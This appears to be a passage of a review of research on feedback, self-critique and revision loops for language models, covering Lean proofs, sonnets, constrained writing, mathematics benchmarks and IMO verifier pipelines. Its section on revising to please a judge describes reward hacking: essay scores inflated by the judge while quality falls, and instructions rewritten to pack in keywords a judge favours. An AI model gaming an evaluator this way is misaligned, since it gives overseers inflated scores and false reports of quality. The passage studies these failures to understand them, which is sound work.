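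Copying probably caused that damage. When the prompt contained the model's own failed proof, Qwen reproduced that proof exactly in 16.6% of new attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. When the researchers replaced it with a failed proof of another theorem, the models almost never repeated their own earlier proof, and their scores returned to 42 and 33.

Even Qwen's benefit from the error message was mostly limited to one kind of mistake. Of the 22 additional problems it solved, 17 came from a group of 50 in which the failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean. The message showed that the checker did not recognize the old terms, but stating the required version in the original prompt might have helped as much.

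Li and Li also let the loop run for 64 attempts on 11 problems per model. Qwen solved 44.5% of its runs with failed proofs and error messages in the prompt and 62.8% with blind retries, a gap that could be chance with so few problems. DeepSeek-Prover solved 24.5% and 75.3%, a gap much harder to attribute to chance. Each attempt with this history also required over 9,000 input tokens, compared with fewer than 150 for a blind retry, so the advantage of blind retries was even larger when both methods had the same total token budget. When Li and Li counted only the tokens that the models wrote, Qwen did equally well with both methods, but DeepSeek-Prover still did worse with the history.

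Two studies of small code-writing models found similar results. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) reports that showing a model its failed program produced the fewest solutions of any condition. Adding facts from running the program made up for the loss but did not beat blind sampling. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), blind sampling also beat repair with an equal number of attempts, and feedback made results worse for the smallest models.

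These results come from small or medium-sized models and don't hold in Blocksworld, but they show that the choice of control matters. Cupiał and colleagues' control kept the student's earlier attempts in its context. If those attempts held the student back, as they did in Lean, part of the advantage of feedback over that control may have come from undoing the harm, and a comparison with fresh attempts would show a smaller advantage.

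## Writing to fixed rules

Li and Li found that it can be better to start again after a failed proof, but a sonnet with one bad rhyme may need only a single line changed. Writing also allows far more acceptable answers than most puzzles. A proper Sudoku has one solution, while a poet could write any number of sonnets that contain three given words.

Local repair can succeed much more often than writing a new draft. Suppose a text must include 25 given words, and the student leaves out each one with a probability of 5%, independently. A draft then contains all 25 with probability 0.95²⁵, or 28%, and two drafts written without feedback give a 48% chance that at least one is complete. If a program instead lists the words missing from the first draft, and the student adds each of them with a probability of 95% without losing any others, the second draft is complete 94% of the time. The advantage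 shrinks if repairs often break something else, as they did in graph coloring.

A program can check a poem's line count and required words and, with more difficulty, its rhyme and syllables, but it can't judge whether the poem is good. Even simple checks may not fit the rule, because some rules apply to only part of a text. According to *LIFT* (2026), the benchmarks IFEval and IFBench test every rule against the whole response, so neither covers a rule that applies only to, say, the last paragraph.

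### A sonnet in two drafts

Diallo and colleagues print a complete run in which GPT-4 had to write a Shakespearean sonnet containing the words "attacks", "incredible" and "reduction". The rules required exactly 14 lines of 10 or 11 syllables each and the rhyme scheme ABAB CDCD EFEF GG. They also required proper punctuation, natural use of the given words, and lines that all contributed to the theme.

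The checking program looked up words in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which lists the sounds of each word and marks the stressed vowels. Two words normally count as rhyming if their sounds match from the last stressed vowel to the end. The program also used two other Python libraries, one that counts syllables and one that hyphenates words. These can help with words missing from the dictionary, such as "unstrange", which GPT-4 made up for line 7. A line passed if any of its pronunciations had 10 or 11 syllables.

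The first four lines of the draft ended in "retreat", "awe", "repeat" and "war". The program reported only that the solution was incorrect, so the teacher had to find the fault. The teacher replied that "war" should rhyme with "awe" but instead rhymed with "roar", "deplore" and "before" in other quatrains (groups of four lines). As its prompt required, it pointed to the faulty line without rewriting it.

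The objection to rhyming "awe" with "war" depends on accent. The dictionary records American pronunciation, in which "war" ends with an r sound. In much of England the two words rhyme perfectly.

The student changed "the claws of war" to "the jaws of law", left the other 13 lines alone, and the teacher accepted the poem. These are the line endings of the accepted draft:

| Part | Line endings | Required scheme | Actual scheme |
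|---|---|---|---|
| First quatrain | retreat, awe, repeat, law | ABAB | ABAB |
| Second quatrain | change, roar, unstrange, deplore | CDCD | CDCD |
| Third quatrain | sly, before, deny, swore | EFEF | EDED |
| Couplet | guide, tide | GG | GG |

The teacher objected to a rhyme shared between quatrains, then accepted a draft in which the second and third quatrains still shared one. It also missed that line 12, "That we shall rise, stronger than we swore", has nine syllables in both drafts. The printed run doesn't include a result from the program for the second draft, so the teacher may have accepted the poem without one, or the program may have missed the same faults.

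The revision also damaged the sense. The poem is about fear, attacks and courage, but in the revised version the law shatters peace. Diallo and colleagues scored sonnets on line count, rhyme scheme and meter, so this kind of damage doesn't lower the score. One run can't show how often the teacher missed faults, but the paper's sonnet scores depend on how strictly the final check applied the rules.

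*LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) describes a stricter loop for rhymed poems in Greek. A program works out syllables and stress by rule, checks every pair of lines that should rhyme, and puts the errors it finds into the next prompt. The program also decides when to stop. If the poem still fails after 15 attempts, the system returns it with a warning.

### Thirty words and a clearer prompt

Early evidence that feedback helps with rule-bound writing came from CommonGen-Hard, a task Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023. The student has to write a coherent sentence using 20 to 30 given words, and the score measures how many of them it includes. With self-critique, ChatGPT's score rose from 44.0 to 67.0, GPT-3.5's from 28.0 to 37.0 and GPT-4's from 15.0 to 45.0. Madaan and colleagues thought the task suited revision because a first draft can easily miss some words and a huge number of sentences would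 be acceptable.

Huang and colleagues noticed that the prompt for the first draft did not make clear that the sentence had to include every word, though the feedback prompt included a question about which words were missing. They added one instruction to the first prompt: "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts".

| First prompt | Score of first draft | Score after the loop |
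|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported it | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| With the added instruction | 81.8 | 75.1 |

One call with the clearer prompt beat seven calls with the original prompt and feedback. Adding the feedback loop to the clearer prompt made the result worse.

The comparison is imperfect because the new instruction also asked for a paragraph, which has more room for 30 words than a sentence. In the paper's example, the original prompt produced one sentence with 16 of the 30 words. The new prompt produced a paragraph of over 200 words with all of them except "rest". The loop may also have lowered the score because its feedback and revision prompts came from the version of the task that asked for a sentence. A program could have prevented the loss by counting the required words in each draft and keeping the draft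 with the most.

These models are long out of date, but the result shows why Huang and colleagues warned against leaving requirements out of the first prompt.

### Learning the requirements from the feedback

A larger test with newer models supports the same conclusion. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, California bar exam essays and university humanities questions. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no requirements, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. The student models wrote a first answer without the checklist and could then revise it up to four times.

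The table gives the percentage of answers that passed under three conditions. The student received either no feedback, the whole checklist without being told which requirements it had missed, or only the requirements that the judge had marked as missed.

| Student | Feedback | First answer | After one revision | After up to four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.3 |
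| | Whole checklist | 29.5 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| | Missed requirements | 29.5 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| | Whole checklist | 4.7 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| | Missed requirements | 4.7 | 43.2 | 69.7 |

Most of the gain from the first revision therefore came from learning what the requirements were. Llama did slightly better with the whole checklist than with a list of its own failures. The judge's findings became valuable in later rounds, when they put both students about 20 points ahead. By then the students had known the requirements for several rounds, so missing instructions can't explain that lead.

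The scores probably overstate how much the feedback helped. Models used reference answers to write most of the checklists, which people then edited, so a checklist item for a mathematics problem may reveal part of the solution. The same judge chose the feedback and marked the final answers, so a student that satisfied its particular reading of a requirement would pass. The researchers would have had to put the checklist in the first prompt to match the test by Huang and colleagues.

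Lee and colleagues also tried giving students feedback on only half of the checklist. The students met most of the requirements in that half but had much more trouble with the rest. Small models struggled even with complete feedback. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1%, while Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%.

Revealing requirements gradually may itself make the student's writing worse. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), models from six open families wrote creative texts while receiving new requirements over five to nine turns. The texts failed to meet some of the requirements and lost some of their narrative structure. The evidence on structure is weaker, because it comes mainly from automated judges, and the people who rated a sample of 50 pairs agreed poorly with one another. Even so, if the rules are known at the start,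 there is no good reason to make the student learn them through repeated rejections.

### Repairing a flawed answer

Feedback has a clearer advantage when it contains something the student couldn't have got from the prompt. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this by giving a model a flawed answer to revise, with or without a user's comment. The model revised the same answer once in each condition, so extra attempts can't explain the difference.

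The synthetic data started from 500 answers to hard questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each, for example by reversing a condition or deleting a crucial detail, and wrote the kind of short complaint a user might type. The real data were 1,000 cases from logged conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision had fixed the problem.

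| Data | Student | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| | Qwen3-8B (small) | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% |
| | Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% |

The paper's text gives lower synthetic figures for the small model, 42.7% and 77.9%, but the gain is similar.

The synthetic feedback behind these figures counts as leakage because it includes the correction, such as the comparison sign the code should have used. When the comments described the problem without the correction, the gain over no feedback fell to about 6 points for the large model and 17 for the small one. When they said only that something was wrong, the gains were about 3 and 10 points, roughly a third of the gains from full comments.

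The figures for real conversations are less reliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with a person's using Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.81 for the synthetic data and 0.24 for the real data.

The researchers left creative writing out of the main synthetic results because the method for planting errors often failed there. People who checked 32 altered texts found about 41% still acceptable. Replacing one name in a story with another, for example, need not make the story wrong. When the researchers included the creative prompts, the large model's rate was 96.9% with feedback but fell to 77.1% without it, probably because a student, however capable, can't infer which of many acceptable versions the user wanted.

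### Revising to please a judge

A loop can also ask a model to judge the quality of the whole text. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that such a judge can reject corrections prompted by good feedback. They took 215 real cases in which the large model had fixed the problem only when given the user's comment, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the revisions made with and without the comment, which the judge did not see. In 62.8% of these cases, it preferred the revision that had not fixed the problem. On synthetic errors, it chose the corrected answer in 54.6% of such cases. Revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which the judge seems to have favored. A loop that kept whichever draft this judge preferred would often discard the correction.

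When a student revises repeatedly for the same judge, the score can rise while the writing gets worse, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* with 23 personal essays from college applications. For five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Human readers with a background in the humanities scored the drafts using the same rubric. Three people read each draft, and nobody read two drafts of the same essay.

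With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than the human readers did. In the last round, the readers' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which both sets of scores kept improving. Depth, detail and style stopped improving after one round or got worse.

The judge's access to earlier drafts seems to have caused much of the inflation. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the preceding conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between its scores and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the writer saw different amounts of the history. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human readers thought its later drafts were improving. The models are old and the sample was only 23 essays, but showing the judge just the current draft is an easy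 precaution.

More recent loops have the same design weakness. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), an editor model's scores rose in every round, with the biggest gain after the first critique. But the editor's prompt included its previous evaluation and asked whether the new story was an improvement. *MaRGen* (2025), which describes a system for writing market research reports, raises the possibility that its reviewer gave higher scores because it expected each revision to be better. To test this, the researchers had a model compare two versions without knowing which was later, and it consistently preferred the later one. Expectation therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the test doesn't rule out the possibility that the model favored later versions because it shares the writer's preferences.

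How much a text appears to improve also depends on who grades it. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the average score over 147 runs rose from 59% to 76% in three rounds, and only 5 of those 17 points came in the last round. The gain was 14 points with GPT-6 Sol as the grader and 32 with Haiku 4.5. Much of the larger gain came from Haiku 4.5 having scored seven of its 21 first drafts at zero. Breaking certain rules set the whole score to zero, so fixing one violation could raise a project's score greatly even if the rest of the project changed little.

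Removing the judge doesn't solve the problem either. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) reports that answers grew wordier when a model kept revising without a judge to filter out bad revisions, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. With a judge, later versions improved more consistently. *Recipes for Creativity* (2026) similarly concludes that the design of the evaluator matters more than additional search, although its measure of quality also came from models.

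*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes reward hacking in a loop that rewrote a model's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords when it assessed the model's explanations. The loop changed the instructions so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those keywords, which raised the score without improving the content. The developers had tuned this kind of judge on 15 code directories, where it matched human labels exactly 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them exactly 51.9% of the time.

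## Arithmetic and mathematical reasoning

Most mathematics problems in benchmarks have a single correct answer, so researchers can count how many wrong answers a revision corrects and how many correct answers it makes wrong. But the student normally has no answer key, so the student or its teacher has to judge when to stop revising.

### Right answers changed to wrong ones

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested how much that judgment matters. They gave models grade-school word problems from GSM8K and had each model answer, review its answer for mistakes, and answer again with the review in its prompt. In one condition, the researchers checked each answer against the key and stopped the loop once an answer was correct. In the other, the model went through two rounds without the key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

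| Model | First answer | With the key | One round without the key | Two rounds without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |

As in Huang and colleagues' test on multi-document questions, the answer key helped only by protecting correct answers from revision. Without that protection, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer on about three quarters of the problems, but its changes to the rest more often made a correct answer wrong than fixed a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not identify which of their answers were wrong.

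As the earlier formula implies, revision without a checker can lower accuracy the most when the model is strong. If GPT-4 spoiled 5% of its correct answers, it would lose more accuracy than it could gain by correcting all its mistakes. Rewording the review prompt changed the size of the loss, but no version brought GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2 back to the accuracy of their first answers.

The drop was larger on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Wrong options in that test often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems may push it toward one of these options.

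Huang and colleagues also tested multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They compared three debating copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote over the same number of independent answers.

| Responses per problem | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

Debate did improve on a single answer, which scored 76.7%. But going from six responses to nine raised the voting score by 2.9 points without improving the debate score. Debate also takes more computation per response, because each copy has to read the others' answers. Comparing debate only with a single answer would have made the gain look like an effect of the criticism, even though voting achieves it with less computation.

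### What replaced word problems

GSM8K is no longer hard enough to distinguish current models. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes both GSM8K and MATH, a harder collection of high-school problems, as largely solved. Researchers now use competition problems with numerical answers, such as those from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and problems that require a full proof.

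Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering, and this reasoning often includes checks and second thoughts. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two such models to criticize and revise their answers to the 2024 AIME problems. Accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.7% for the smaller model and from 72.1% to 72.9% for the larger one. Unlike with Llama 2, revision did no harm, but with only 30 problems, gains this small could be due to chance. The larger model wrote an informative critique in only 8.5% of cases, and the smaller model never did.

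### Refining against resampling

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, argue that extra computation does more good when it improves a few solutions than when it produces many. Their method combines self-critique with voting:

1. The model writes eight independent solutions.
2. It continues or rewrites each solution.
3. It criticizes the new version, or confirms that it found no error.
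4. It corrects the solution in light of the critique.
5. After four rounds of steps 2 to 4, a program takes a majority vote over the eight final answers.

The researchers tested four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. On average, all four did better than with a vote over eight unrefined solutions. For two of the models, the researchers also left out the critique, so that the model corrected each solution without one. These are the average scores over the five sets:

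| Model | Vote over eight solutions | Refinement without critiques | Refinement with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2 | 21.9 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0 | 42.7 | 44.6 |

Roughly two thirds of the gain came from rewriting without any critique. The critique stage may account for the rest, but it also gave the model an extra call in every round, so the content of the critiques might not be the cause. The scores are also noisy. On one set, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% with two rounds of refinement, 35.0% with three and 42.5% with four, while adding critiques on the same set changed the two Qwen models' scores by only 2.5 and 5 points.

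The smaller Qwen model's results on 500 MATH problems are especially odd. The model scored 29.4% with voting, 55.6% with refinement but no critiques, and 58.0% with critiques. Refinement without critiques scored nearly twice as high as voting, so many of the first solutions may simply have been unfinished or lacked a readable final answer.

Bilal and colleagues also counted repairs and regressions. Among the answers chosen by vote, refinement continued to repair some in every round and spoiled relatively few. But when individual solutions were compared immediately before and after the correction step, some models in some rounds had spoiled more answers than they repaired. Much of this damage did not show in the voted answers because the solutions rarely went wrong together. The failure that Huang and colleagues found in 2023 was therefore still present, but using eight parallel solutions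 reduced its effect.

The paper's example of a successful critique is not convincing. The problem asks for an angle in a triangle ABC in which AB = BC, and the answer is 28°. The student had already reached 28° before the critique, which objected to its reasoning. The objection was partly right, but the critique also introduced a right angle that is not in the problem and proposed the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle negative. The student did not use the equation. It wrote a new argument that again gave 28° but treated the angles at B and C as equal, although AB = BC makes the angles at A and C equal. Bilal and colleagues describe this argument as valid. Checking the final answer could not have revealed the mistake, because the answer was correct.

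The method also uses more computation, calling the model 104 times per problem, compared with eight for the vote. If eight solutions take eight times as much computation as one, the paper's estimates imply that refinement used about 6 times as much as voting for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 34 times as much for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With equal computation, the vote would have included about 48 solutions for the first model and 270 for the second. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not make this comparison, and without it the experiment doesn't establish that refining beats resampling. They argue that extra solutions add little because they tend to repeat the same reasoning. On AIME problems, 32 solutions fell into only about 2.5 groups on average, but a program grouped them by similarity of the text, and similar solutions can still end in different answers.

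### Feedback from a sound checker

When a program can check the answer, the student doesn't have to judge its own work. Balunović and colleagues used the checking programs from MathConstruct to give feedback to o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. One problem requires ten sequences in which each entry counts how often its position number appears, with positions numbered from zero. When a model offered the sequence 1, 0, the checker reported that 1 occurred once and should have occurred zero times, which identified an error without supplying a correct sequence.

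With such feedback, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 66.9%, so the loop fixed about 16% of its failures. The researchers did not test retries without feedback. If 16% of those retries succeeded, retrying each failed problem once would have raised accuracy as much.

The 60.5% baseline already included feedback from a separate program, which flagged answers it could not parse and allowed the student up to two corrections. This feedback had raised o3-mini's accuracy by about 15 points, more than twice the gain from the mathematical feedback. Some of this gain came from the extra attempts, since models that had offered no solution at first often solved the problem, or guessed, when asked again.

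Balunović and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a student could gain by writing its own checker. In their first trials, models could not write correct checkers. A better model helped more than the checkers did, as GPT-5 later scored 82.0% without them.

### A verifier that lists gaps in a proof

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants have to prove their answers, and a correct final number earns little without an argument. An answer key is therefore not enough to check the work, and no program can reliably check a proof written in ordinary language. Huang and Yang, who were not involved in the 2023 study, use a model for this job. Their pipeline works as follows:

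1. The model writes a solution. Its prompt puts rigor above reaching an answer and tells it to give only partial results if it can't finish.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, now acting as the verifier, checks the solution step by step and writes a report on every problem it finds.
4. An optional review removes mistaken complaints from the report.
5. The model revises the solution with the help of the report, and the pipeline returns to step 3.
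6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

The verifier's prompt forbids it to correct errors or fill gaps. It must classify each flaw as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be true but its proof is incomplete. After a critical error, the verifier skips the steps that depend on it but still checks independent parts, such as a separate case. After a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues checking. One report can therefore cover the whole proof, whereas MathConstruct's checkers stop at the first fault. The verifier receives no reference solution, so it can reveal a correct proof only if it derives one itself.

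With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in every role, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had earlier let each model make 32 attempts at each problem and choose one to submit. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini on a university competition, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

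These are large gains, and the 32 attempts make the IMO baseline stronger than most. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critique. Gemini almost always used up its allowance of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft, so step 2 gave it a second allowance before any feedback from the verifier. Huang and Yang saw clear improvement at that step. They also repeated the whole procedure until it produced an accepted solution, without giving the baseline the same total computation. The pipeline selected its solutions with a strict check repeated five times, while the baseline used the model's own choice among its attempts. Running the same check on a large number of fresh solutions would show how much of the gain came from better selection.

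### Training the verifier and searching a pool of proofs

A verifier can correctly give a flawed proof a low score but describe the wrong flaw. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) rewarded a verifier when its scores matched those of mathematicians, so it could receive the full reward while reporting faults that did not exist. They then trained a second model to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and made the verifier's reward depend on this check as well. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained just as accurate.

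Self-critique was weak here too. When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then trained the proof-writing model to assess its own work honestly, so that one model could eventually both write and verify proofs.

For the hardest problems, the system starts with a pool of 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 highest-scoring proofs and pairs each with eight of its critiques, preferring those that found a fault. For every pair, it writes a revised proof. The search continues until one proof passes all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians judged the final proofs. The system solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition on which the best human score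 was 90.

One difficult problem could take about 8,000 revised proofs, and Shao and colleagues did not test how well 8,000 proofs written from scratch would have done under the same checks. In a smaller experiment, the average proof improved as they allowed the model more rounds of revision. But the model stopped once it gave its own proof full marks, so a model that wrote a new proof from scratch after each rejection might also have improved.

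### The 2026 Olympiad

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, built a similar system from three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from NVIDIA. In the first round, the three versions write 384 proofs in total. Two of the versions then each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if it gets full marks all 16 times. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the best proofs, attaches up to eight critiques to each, and has the three versions write 192 revisions. This can continue for eight rounds.

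The system entered the 2026 IMO officially and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the threshold for a gold medal. It received full marks on four problems. It found three of those proofs in the first round, before any student saw a critique, and the fourth through revision in the second round. On the other two problems, the system never accepted a proof and submitted its highest-ranked attempts, which earned one point each.

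The acceptance rule is very strict. Moshkov and colleagues tested it on 300 difficult proofs, using a jury of models from three other companies as the reference. The rule falsely accepted 1.1% of the flawed proofs and falsely rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring full marks from only 14 of the 16 judgments would have reduced false rejections to 59.4% but raised false acceptances to 17.0%. So many false rejections would be a serious problem in a simple loop. Here, rejected proofs stay in the pool, so a false rejection mostly delays the search, while a false acceptance ends it with a flawed proof.

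Repeated judgments can't remove errors that the judges share. If a verifier missed a flaw 20% of the time and its errors were independent, five checks would all miss it only 0.03% of the time. But one of the 25 proofs that the system accepted in practice runs was worthless because it relied on a false claim of symmetry. All three versions of Nemotron gave it full marks in all 24 of their judgments. At the end of the IMO, the system's own judges put its total at about 32 points, and so did the outside jury, which the researchers consulted only after the run. Both gave too much credit to the two unsolved problems.

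Of the three pipelines, this one comes closest to comparing revision with resampling. On 30 practice problems, one version of the model had proofs accepted for 13 problems after 128 fresh attempts and for 14 after 256. In a separate run, the same version had proofs accepted for 7 problems after 128 fresh attempts and for 12 after a further 128 revisions. The outside jury gave those 12 proofs 82 of a possible 84 points, so the revisions did more than satisfy the system's own judges.

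The two runs used different prompts, and the second had a stricter acceptance rule, which left more easy problems still to solve. The difference is still good evidence that revising promising proofs was a better use of attempts than starting again. It doesn't show that the critiques were responsible, because the students also saw the best proofs so far. To test that, Moshkov and colleagues would have needed a run in which the students revised the same proofs without the critiques.

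### Proofs that a program can check

Proofs written in Lean avoid the problem of unreliable judges, but Li and Li found no advantage for feedback over fresh attempts there. Qwen's success rate per attempt was about the same whether it saw its failed proof and the error message or started afresh, but its successes with feedback came from fewer problems. Neither of the models they tested had been chosen or adapted for learning from Lean's messages over several rounds.

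In *OProver*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically for such repairs. In each round, the student sees the theorem, some related proofs, its latest failed proof and Lean's error message, but not its older attempts. They fixed the total number of attempts and varied how they divided it between separate runs and rounds of repair within each run. On four of five benchmarks, once the budget reached a moderate size, the best results came from 16 rounds per run, the most they tried. On the hardest benchmark, built from Putnam problems, the larger model solved 11.3% with eight rounds and 10.7% with 16, with a budget of 256 attempts. When each run is likely to fail, the extra repairs don't make up for having fewer runs.

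With an equal number of attempts, repair did better than starting fresh. But repair prompts are longer and so take more compute, and special training may have made the student better at repairing than at starting fresh. The researchers also report that removing feedback lowered the larger model's score on the Putnam problems from 11.3% to 7.0%, but the version without feedback had only one attempt in each run, so the drop includes the effect of losing the extra attempts.

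*VERITAS* (2026) isolates the effect of error information more cleanly. The system builds proofs in Lean over several rounds. In one test, the researchers let the search continue but hid the rejected attempts and error messages from the model that proposes the next steps. The system then proved 4 fewer theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5 fewer with GPT-6 Luna, about 2% of its total in each case. Later rounds that continued from steps Lean had already confirmed added 8 and 13 theorems, so keeping correct work helped about twice as much as showing the model its failures.

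## Whether students act on correct feedback

A student may repeat a wrong answer even after a teacher correctly identifies the error and explains it clearly, which limits how much a good teacher can achieve. Diallo and colleagues saw GPT-4 do this even after a teacher with the answer key had corrected it. Students also sometimes give up a right answer because someone questions it, and this tendency determines how much harm a bad teacher does.

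### Ten rounds with a teacher that has the answer

In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2025) tested the first failure under conditions that strongly favored the student. They gave the teacher the correct answer to every problem, and a worked solution where the dataset included one. After each wrong answer, the teacher commented and the student tried again, for up to ten rounds. The student's prompt included all its earlier attempts and the teacher's comments on them. The students were Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models from Meta.

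There were nine tasks: two sets of competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH), multiplication of five-digit numbers in ordinary and in hexadecimal notation, two collections of factual questions, and three multiple-choice exams. The hardest of the exams, GPQA, covers graduate-level science. The researchers compared binary feedback with two kinds of critique:

- In self-generated feedback, a copy of the student model wrote the critique after seeing the correct answer.
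- In strong-model feedback, a more capable model wrote the critique from the same material. In the printed examples this model is GPT-4.1 mini.

Accuracy was generally lowest with binary feedback and highest with strong-model feedback. Llama-4-Maverick scored 26.7 points higher on AIME (eight of the 30 problems) and 10.6 points higher on GPQA with the strong model's critiques than with binary feedback. Both conditions allowed the same number of attempts, so the difference must come from what the critiques contained.

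The detailed feedback probably contained part of the solution. A filter masked the final answer but left the worked steps visible on most tasks. Jiang and colleagues recognized this problem in ordinary multiplication and masked the partial products too. In hexadecimal multiplication they masked only the final sum, so the student had little to do but add the partial products. The gain from detailed feedback is therefore an upper estimate of the gain from guidance alone.

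The same leak strengthens the study's main finding, because even with so much help, accuracy leveled off below the ceiling that Jiang and colleagues calculated for a student that used all the feedback.

The multiple-choice exams give the clearest evidence because the quality of the advice hardly matters on them. A GPQA question has four options, so a student that is still wrong after ten attempts has chosen already rejected options at least seven times, unless some of its replies contained no readable answer.

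### What the researchers counted as resistance

To find out why some problems stayed unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, read the exchanges and classify each failure by cause: the student not following the feedback, a fault in the feedback, or something else, such as an ambiguous problem. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its decisions in a sample. The table gives the percentages for Claude 3.7.

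| Task | Extended thinking | Student didn't follow feedback | Faulty feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | No | 64.6 | 28.0 | 7.4 |
| | Yes | 62.8 | 30.8 | 6.4 |
| GPQA | No | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Yes | 85.7 | 14.3 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | No | 72.4 | 25.0 | 2.6 |
| | Yes | 71.7 | 28.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | No | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Yes | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The highest percentages come from few cases. AIME has only 30 problems, and 85.7% and 14.3% match six sevenths and one seventh, so the AIME row may cover as few as seven failures.

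The paper calls the first category "resistance", which also suggests more than o4-mini could determine. Its instructions defined the category as failing to incorporate feedback properly, which covers both a student that ignored the advice and one that tried to follow it but made a new algebra mistake. On a hard AIME problem, the second case seems at least as likely.

The paper's example of resistance is doubtful for a different reason. Its answer key is probably wrong, or at least disputable. The question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution, and the options were rice, wheat, barley and millet. Llama-4-Scout answered wheat and mentioned Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding varieties of it. The teacher objected and told the student to look for the cereal "first targeted for increasing yields in the early stages", but the student reconsidered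 and answered wheat again. Histories of the Green Revolution usually start with Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico, so the hint fits wheat well and the student had good reason to keep its answer.

Teachers that had the right answer also made mistakes. In a question about an unpaid insurance premium, GPT-4.1 mini wrote that the insurer's duty to pay normally depends on the premiums, which led the student away from the correct option. The paper's sample solution for multiplying 19,365 × 12,534, which was supposed to guarantee correct feedback, lists four correct partial products but adds them up to 242,579,910 instead of 242,720,910. If the program produced that total, and it isn't just a slip in the printed example, some of the "near-perfect" feedback on multiplication was wrong.

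None of this fully explains the plateau. On GPQA, o4-mini attributed at most one failure in seven to the feedback, and the argument from repeated options doesn't depend on o4-mini's judgment. But students probably disregard good advice in a smaller share of failures than the table suggests.

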